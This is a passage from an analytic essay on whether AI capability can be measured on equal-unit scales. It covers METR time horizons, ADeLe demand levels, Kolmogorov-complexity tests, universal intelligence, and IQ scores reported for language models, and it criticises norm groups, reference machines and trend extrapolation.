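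Uneven errors in the recorded times are a bigger problem than uniform ones. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, who were twice as fast as the people who did the ten-minute tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would be half what they should be, and the trend would be missing one doubling. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Even a well-established doubling time would only measure how quickly task length grows, not how much ability each doubling adds.

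### Reaction time

Psychologists had already tried to use time to put intelligence on a ratio scale. Arthur Jensen, whose book on the general factor Warne cites on equal intervals, spent decades measuring reaction times, and his *Clocking the Mind* (2006) makes the case for them. In a typical experiment, one of several lamps lights up and the person presses the button beside it as fast as possible. People with higher IQs tend to be slightly faster. Jensen hoped that milliseconds, which have a true zero and a constant length, would let researchers measure intelligence without norm groups or arbitrary points.

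Milliseconds are a ratio scale of reaction time. They would be a ratio scale of intelligence only if intelligence were proportional to them, and Jensen's correlations were too weak to show that or to rule out other relations. Suppose three people react in 200, 250 and 333 milliseconds. The gaps are 50 and 83 milliseconds. As speeds, these are five, four and three reactions per second, so the gaps are equal. Both scales have a true zero, and psychologists have no evidence for which one gives the right gaps in intelligence. The choice between minutes and doublings for time horizons raises the same problem.

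Reaction time is an even weaker guide to ability for machines than for humans. A company can make a model answer twice as fast by running it on more hardware, without changing any of its answers. METR avoids this problem by timing humans instead of the AI, but its unit depends on the humans it hires.

### Rating what a task demands

Time combines everything that makes a task hard into one number. ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, instead rates tasks on 18 separate scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and particular kinds of knowledge. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides a rubric for each scale that describes what a task requires at each level, from 0 to 5 and above. A language model reads a question and assigns its levels. A long but simple arithmetic problem might get a 1 for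 reasoning and a 4 for attention. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* covers 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks.

Researchers then plot how often an AI system succeeds at each level of a demand and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This method works for a single system. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that item response theory needs a population of test-takers to estimate difficulty, whereas language models can now rate difficulty cheaply from the question alone, and an AI system can answer thousands of questions. A model's level should therefore stay the same when rival models improve or someone adds coding benchmarks, but its place on a capability index can change.

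*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the ADeLe levels as a ratio scale, with an absolute zero and consistent differences between levels. A rubric can supply the order, and perhaps the zero, if level 0 means that a task makes no demand of that kind. It can't as clearly supply equal steps. Describing five increasingly hard kinds of reasoning doesn't show that level 4 exceeds level 3 by as much as level 3 exceeds level 2. Successful predictions wouldn't show it either, since Lord's stretch works on rated levels too if the curve relating level to success can take any shape. Evidence for equal steps would be one logistic curve with a single slope that fitted many systems on the original numbers but not after the levels were renumbered unevenly.

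Romero and colleagues offer a different basis for the steps, which is how many people in the world could answer the question. If p is that share, the level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, each level up cuts the share of people who can answer a question to a tenth, so 10% can answer a question at level 1, 1% at level 2, and 0.1% at level 3. The deviation IQ also turns shares of people into points, but it uses the normal curve. The table assumes that the people who can answer a question are those with the highest IQs.

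| Level (B = 10) | Share of people who succeed | IQ that the same share reaches | IQ points above the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 119 | |
| 2 | 1% | 135 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 146 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 156 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 164 | 8 |

Equal steps in L correspond to smaller and smaller steps in IQ as questions get harder. At the easy end, the mismatch is larger and goes the other way. Questions that 90% and 50% of people can answer are only about a quarter of a level apart in L, but 19 points apart in IQ. At most one of the two scales can have equal units of ability, and we can't tell which, if either, does from the shares of people who succeed.

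The claim to a ratio scale has further problems. Romero and colleagues say that the original ADeLe levels correspond roughly to log_B(√B / p), which is one half more than their new formula gives. A question that 1% of people can answer is then at level 2 on the new scale and about 2.5 on the original, and a question that 0.01% can answer is at 4 and about 4.5. The second question is twice as demanding as the first on the new scale but 1.8 times as demanding on the original, so the two cannot both be ratio scales of the same demand. Romero and colleagues also say that equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal amounts, which is nearly true only when success is rare. A one-level step from 90% to 9% divides the odds by 91, whereas a step from 1% to 0.1% divides them by about 10.

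Under this formula, doubling the level squares the share of people who succeed, so 10% becomes 1% and 1% becomes 0.01%. "Twice the level" therefore has an exact meaning, but it describes how rare success is among people.

Romero and colleagues answer such doubts by saying they see no objection in principle to agreeing on units for cognitive capabilities, as people did in physics. The metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and scientists chose the freezing and boiling of water as fixed points for temperature. Agreement can settle the size of a unit, but it cannot make the steps on a scale equal. The metre's inventors did not need agreement for that, because lengths already met Hölder's conditions.

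Calibrating to the world population also makes the scale depend on a norm group again. No test has sampled all of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had a language model use results from school surveys such as PISA and from other tests to estimate how everyone alive would have done, given differences in age, schooling, health and language. They checked the method by having the model predict a full sample's results from part of the sample, and the errors were low for the best prompts. But nobody can check the worldwide estimates this way, least of all for questions that one person in 100,000 can answer. And if schooling improves, p will rise and a question's level will fall, even though the question hasn't changed.

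The calibration does make the 18 scales comparable by how rare each level is among people. If the best base is 10 for one capability and 4 for another, level 3 means one person in 1,000 on the first scale and one in 64 on the second. Converting both to the same base shows which is rarer. Using this method, Romero and colleagues found that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other capabilities. This finding compares ranks, so it doesn't require equal steps in level to represent equal amounts of ability.

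### Complexity in bits

A unit that depended on neither clocks nor populations would avoid these difficulties. The main candidate comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines the Kolmogorov complexity of an object as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A thousand letters that alternate between a and b have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a thousand random letters have high complexity because no program does much better than listing them all.

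José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who later helped create ADeLe, used this idea around 2000 to build the C-test, an intelligence test in which people continue series of letters. He calculated the difficulty of each series from its pattern before anyone took the test. Since Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, he used a variant that counts the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between letters going backwards from a and letters skipping forwards, so the next letter is g. People solved fewer series as the complexity rose, and their scores correlated with their results on a conventional IQ test.

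These results support the order of difficulty, but they don't settle whether a three-bit difference is the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. The Lexile formula also predicts difficulty in advance, but it uses features of text that matter for reading, while complexity applies to any pattern. Someone who searched for the pattern by trying every program in order of length would need about twice as long for each extra bit, so bits would correspond to the logarithm of search time. We would then have to choose again between minutes and doublings as the unit.

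The unit also depends on a reference machine, meaning the programming language used to write the shortest program. In a language with a built-in command for interleaving two series, the harder series above might need fewer bits than the easier one. A theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that no object's complexity differs between them by more than c bits, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other.

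A few hundred bits for a translator hardly matter for very long objects, but for a letter series with a complexity of 9 or 12, the constant c can be larger than the complexity itself. If changing the language added exactly c bits to every series, it would preserve the interval scale, like moving the zero of a thermometer. But c is only an upper limit on the change, so one series may gain bits while another loses them, which alters the gaps between series and sometimes their order. Hernández-Orallo chose a simple machine with a few instructions suited to letters. The agreement with people's results suggests that this was a sensible choice for human solvers, but doesn't make it the only one.

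Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from test questions to a definition of intelligence in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. The result, which they call universal intelligence, has a true zero, and equal differences in score represent equal differences in weighted reward. In that respect it resembles a weighted average of benchmark scores, although its weights are based on complexity instead of being chosen by a committee.

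But those weights depend on the reference machine. The table shows an invented case with only two environments, a maze and a market.

| | Maze | Market | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's reward | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Agent B's reward | 0.4 | 0.9 | |
| Weights on machine 1 (2 bits and 4 bits) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | A 0.21, B 0.16 |
| Weights on machine 2 (4 bits and 2 bits) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | A 0.10, B 0.25 |

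Agent A is more intelligent than agent B on machine 1 but less intelligent on machine 2. The theorem about translators doesn't prevent this, since a difference of c bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent that a computer can run, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which its universal intelligence comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is subjective.

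Defenders can plausibly reply that such machines are contrived, and that the rankings would look sensible on a reasonably simple one. But nobody has found an agreed way to say which machines are simple without first choosing a machine on which to judge them. Universal intelligence also can't be computed exactly, so any practical test has to sample environments and approximate their complexity, which adds further choices. The ranking of two agents holds on every machine only when one earns at least as much reward as the other in every environment. That agent then always scores at least as high, though the size of its lead still depends on the machine the researcher picked.

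## What does an IQ score mean for a machine?

Journalists and forecasters often apply IQ to machines because most people already know the scale. In July 2026, Tracking AI, a website that gives IQ tests to language models, reported scores of 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 130 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A Taiwanese news article, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), described GPT-5.6's score as higher than 99% of people's and as the first above 130 on the site's unpublished test. Tracking AI keeps these questions offline so that they are less likely to appear in models' training data. It also uses a public test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society.

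People may conclude from a score like this that GPT-5.6 would rank above 99% of people, that it has more of whatever IQ tests measure in people, or that its six-point lead over Claude Fable 5 represents the same difference in intelligence as any other six-point gap. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and the evidence for a machine could support one but not the others.

### From right answers to points

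The public test's scoring is easier to follow than the unpublished one's. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Tracking AI's Maxim Lott explains how he began with Mensa Norway's test, which has 35 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with a missing piece. Models often misread the images, so he described each puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could in theory draw it. ChatGPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 right answers, which corresponds to an IQ of 85 on that test.

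Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85. Lott noticed that each question was worth three points near that level, so he continued downwards at the same rate:

IQ = 85 + 3 × (right answers − 13)

By this formula, random guessing, which gets one question in six right, gives an IQ of 63.5. The same rate seems to hold at higher scores. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 25 questions correctly and did better than nine out of ten people, which requires an IQ of about 119. The formula gives 121. If the formula held for the highest scores, answering every question correctly would give an IQ of 151.

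The unpublished test is harder to check. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, from April 2025, said the test had 100 questions and Tracking AI reported the average of a model's seven latest attempts. Tracking AI published no margin of error and did not explain how it converted answers to IQ points, so an outsider can't tell how many questions GPT-5.6 answered correctly to score 136, or which people the score compares it with.

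Small differences between models may also be due to the choice of questions. Under Lott's formula, an IQ of 136 on the public test requires 30 correct answers, and a six-point lead amounts to two questions. A model able to solve 86% of all such puzzles would typically score about two above or below 30 on a particular set of 35. Averaging seven attempts at the same questions does not remove this error.

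### Ranking a machine among people

If a machine solves more puzzles than 99% of the people who tried the same ones, it outranks them at those puzzles, and this claim needs only an ordinal scale. But the people and the machine have to take the same test, and in Lott's original comparison the models read descriptions of puzzles that people see as pictures. A good description does part of the solving by picking out the features that matter, such as the number of sides on a shape. It also gives a human reader much more to remember. To rank a model on the verbal version, someone would have to give that version to a norm group.

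PsyPost describes a study in which the IQ test results of commercial and open-source models varied widely with the format of the questions. CryptoSlate's figures from April 2025 show a similar effect.

| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, reading text | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, looking at images | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
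| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

Models scored anywhere from 11 points lower to 31 points higher on the public test than on the unpublished one, and their order changed. GPT-4o beat the image-reading version of o1 Pro by nine points on the public test and trailed it by 33 on the unpublished one. If the public test were simply easier, every model would gain about the same number of points on it. Some models may have seen the public questions in training, and some may be better at one kind of puzzle. In either case, a model's rank among people depends on which test it took. GPT-5.6's image-reading version did as well as its text version, so the gap between the two formats seems to have closed.

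Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study that rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. They also cite later work which found that rankings stay stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models learn from very different material, so a machine that outranks most people on one set of puzzles may not do so on another.

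Ranks also become less reliable at the top, where norm groups contain few people. Under the normal curve, only about one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported in spring 2026 that the model had beaten 99.96% of humanity. That percentage came from the curve, and confirming it would take a norm group of many thousands.

Some online IQ tests seem to stop working at high scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* compared scores on an online test with the IQs that people reported from earlier tests. The correlation was .6 among people who reported IQs below 140 and −0.02 among those who reported IQs above 140, and the article concluded that the test fails somewhere between 130 and 140. Some of the drop is expected, because correlations shrink when a group covers a narrow range, and people may misreport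 their IQs. But if a test cannot separate people with IQs of 140 and 150, a machine's score of 150 on it means little more than "very high".

A machine can also reach the maximum score on a test, which gives only a lower limit on its ability. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* reported in 2023 that the chatbot did this on two parts of a Wechsler test, one on general knowledge and one on how two things are alike. Even on a perfect test of unlimited length, a score above about 195 could not describe a rank among people now alive, because the top person among eight billion would have an IQ of about 195.

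### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

Random guessing at Lott's puzzles earns an IQ of 63.5, and about one person in 130 scores lower. Nearly all of those people can hold a conversation and learn new things, but a program that prints random letters can't. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It worked because most of the questions came in a few standard formats, and it could do nothing but answer such questions. In both cases, the program's rank is correct but doesn't imply the abilities that usually go with that rank in people.

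Sühr and colleagues use this to make a general argument against giving human tests to AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died. Test developers choose questions and set scores by studying how people answer. The same questions may not indicate the same trait in an AI system, and the system may not have the trait at all.

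The relevant standard is measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers with equal levels of a trait have equal chances on every question. Memory tests could violate this condition. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) contrasts people, who can hold about seven items in mind, with language models, which keep the whole prompt available. To repeat twelve digits, a person has to remember them, but a model can copy them from its input. Memory therefore affects a person's score on this question but has little effect on a model's.

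Sühr and colleagues tested invariance, though for personality rather than intelligence. One item in a standard personality questionnaire, meant to indicate open-mindedness, asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was .60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6%. The item was not strongly related to any of the other four traits either. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave these out.

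This is good evidence that nobody should read GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile. It is less relevant to IQ, because the correct answer to a puzzle doesn't depend on how a model describes itself. The design is also weak because the hundred runs came from one model and differed only by chance, whereas the 470 people differed in open-mindedness. Asking one person the same question a hundred times would not reproduce the loadings from a human sample either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but say that other designs, such as telling the model to answer as different characters, did not produce invariance either.

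Reddy came closer to a direct test for intelligence by giving language models questions based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities that places general intelligence above broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. His results don't support his conclusion that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with these systems, because the scoring seems to have failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an IQ of 121 by one scoring method and 81 by the other. Another AI model, judging the answers, gave Claude 3 Opus higher marks than GPT-4 in all four abilities, including .86 against .46 in mathematics, but Claude's IQ came out as 85 and GPT-4's as 99. Converting marks to IQs requires the average and spread of human scores on the same questions, and Reddy gives no source for either.

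He also reports that every model got 100% on knowledge questions when only an exact match with the expected answer counted. Yet in his own example, a model fails under this rule because it answers "Paris" in a full sentence. An error in the scoring program is a simpler explanation for these results than an alien form of intelligence.

A machine's profile across subtests is more informative than a single IQ score. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) compares successive models with human norms on tasks adapted from the Wechsler adult test. As its title indicates, the models' abilities advanced unevenly.

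Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 145 on verbal tests and 75 on visual ones, for an ordinary-looking average of 110. If the two scores correlate at .5 among people, only about three people in a million have a gap that large. The average is a useful summary for people because someone who averages 110 usually scores near 110 on both, but for this model it would predict almost nothing. Uneven abilities make a single IQ a poor description of the model, though they don't show that the verbal tests measure something different in machines.

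### A general factor among models

Defenders of machine IQ can point out that AI systems, like people, have a general factor. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single factor summarised much of the pattern. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

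For machines, as for people, a general factor doesn't explain why test scores correlate. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all rise with age. A factor analysis would find a general factor that helps predict one measurement from another. But the factor would mostly reflect age, and it would shrink or vanish among children born in the same month.

Training compute could make language models' benchmark scores correlate, as age can with people's test scores. Sühr and colleagues argue that these correlations may reflect a combination of model size and amount of training data. They also describe circular reasoning in which researchers present a new benchmark as a test of general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on older benchmarks. If the older benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence that the new one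 doesn't either. A better test, and one that a benchmark could fail, would be whether its scores are related to things that intelligence predicts in people.

One could argue that a factor driven by compute is still a kind of intelligence, with model size corresponding to some property of the human brain. Compute would also provide a natural unit, since it has a true zero and equal steps. Sühr and colleagues reject defining machine intelligence as compute because they consider it misleading, since people would bring their expectations about human intelligence to the word. In practice, two models with equal compute can also differ greatly in what they can do, because training methods keep improving.

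Researchers could test whether differences in compute explain the general factor by training many models with the same compute but different methods, then checking whether the factor remains. They cannot run an equivalent experiment on people. They would also need to choose the sample of models carefully. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. A factor analysis of such a list would partly reflect similarities between models adapted from the same original.

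Finding the same factor in models and people would not be enough to put them on one scale, because intercepts can differ even when loadings match. Models have read far more than people, so they might do better on every vocabulary question than people with the same general ability. A model's vocabulary score would then overstate its general ability by human standards.

Even models can differ in this way. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of knowledge questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on legal texts would raise a model's overall score, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that the training had raised its general intelligence.

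### One scale for people and machines

Gignac has defended comparisons between people and machines in principle. With Eva Szodorai, he proposed parallel definitions of human and artificial intelligence, both based on the greatest capacity to succeed at new tasks. Under these definitions, an unpublished test like Tracking AI's is useful because a puzzle someone has already seen tests memory. But novelty is a matter of degree, and CryptoSlate notes that a model may have learned the format even if the questions are hidden. A model may have seen thousands of matrix puzzles, while a person taking a single IQ test may never have seen one before.

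Mathematics competitions allow a comparison without an IQ test. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts the young Americans who reach each level of competition in a year, divides by the about 4.1 million born each year, and finds the IQ that the same share of people reach.

| Level | Americans a year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify for the AIME, a national contest | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
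| Join the team for the International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Win a gold medal there | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| Get a perfect score there | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

In July 2026, AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, so the post gives them a "Math IQ" of at least 177. This calculation avoids some of the problems with Tracking AI's tests because people and machines attempted the same questions and the organisers marked both by the same official rules.

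The 177 is still only a rank expressed in points. The calculation also treats everyone who never entered a competition as unable to win one. If ten times as many people could get a perfect score with the right training, the figure would be 171. The spacing between scores again comes from the normal curve. The IQ scale and the scale of Romero and colleagues, in which each level is ten times rarer than the one before, put the same achievements in the same order but space them differently. The step from qualifying for the AIME to winning a gold medal is 4.5 times as large as the step from gold to a perfect score on the IQ scale, and about three times as large on the Romero scale.

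The post presents this as a short-term method. Once machines solve problems that no contestant can, there will be no human frequency to convert into points. Systems can still be compared with each other then, but only on a scale that does not depend on people.

To put people and machines on a joint scale with equal units, researchers would have to give the same varied questions to many people and many models and check whether the order of difficulty is the same for both groups. If people find it easier to count the objects in a picture than to repeat twelve digits, and models find it harder, the results violate independence, and no single ability scale can represent both groups. Keeping only the questions that have the same order of difficulty for both would produce a consistent scale, but it would leave out whatever most distinguishes machines from people.

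### Forecasts and definitions in human units

Some public claims about machine IQ depend only on the order of scores. For example, The Deep Dive quotes Lott's forecast that AIs would be "breaking 140 IQ in 2026", and whether a score passes 140 on a given test does not depend on how the points are spaced. The forecast has a clear outcome on each of Lott's tests, although the outcomes differ. GPT-5.4 Pro met it with 150 on the public test, while GPT-5.6 fell short with 136 on the unpublished one in July.

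CryptoSlate wrote that the rise from o3's 136 to GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 on the public test suggested "acceleration rather than drift". The 14-point rise is nearly one standard deviation in a year, but judging whether progress accelerated requires an earlier period for comparison. Claude 3 was the first model to pass 100, in March 2024, and o3 reached 136 thirteen months later. The table compares the two rises, taking Claude 3's score as 100 and using Lott's formula to calculate the number of right answers.

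| Scale | Claude 3 to o3 (13 months) | o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro (about 12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| IQ points | 36 | 14 |
| Right answers out of 35 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Rarity among people, in powers of ten | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Log-odds of a right answer | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Progress slowed by more than half when measured in IQ points but sped up by about two thirds in log-odds, the unit of the Rasch model. The log-odds rose so much because the average number of wrong answers fell from five to a third of one. But if GPT-5.4 Pro had averaged 34 right answers instead of 34.7, the two steps in log-odds would be equal. Tracking AI also increased the number of attempts per model from two in 2024 to an average of seven in 2025. The scores show that each model did better than the one before, but we can't tell from them whether progress accelerated.

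Extending such a trend makes the problem worse. At 14 points a year, GPT-5.4 Pro's successors would pass 195, the level of the top person alive, in a little over three years, but by Lott's formula the highest possible score on the test is 151.

A definition of superintelligence based on gaps between humans avoids IQ but still requires equal units. For example, someone might define superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best human expert is twice the best expert's lead over an average one. Suppose an average programmer takes 10 hours to finish a task and the best programmer takes 2.5. The table shows how fast a system would have to be to meet the definition.

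| How the gap is measured | Best programmer's lead | Time the system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 7.5 hours | Impossible, since it would have to save 15 of the remaining 2.5 hours |
| Tasks finished per hour | 0.3 more (0.4 against 0.1) | 1 hour |
| Ratio of speeds | 4 times as fast | About 9 minutes |

The trouble comes from the definition, which doesn't specify which differences count as equal. Poor measurement isn't the cause, because all three rows describe the same two programmers and time is a ratio scale. Others could check a forecast that specified the ratio of speeds on a named kind of task. Abilities like judgement and originality have no natural measure such as time, so the definition can't be applied to them until someone finds a scale that can measure the gap between two experts.
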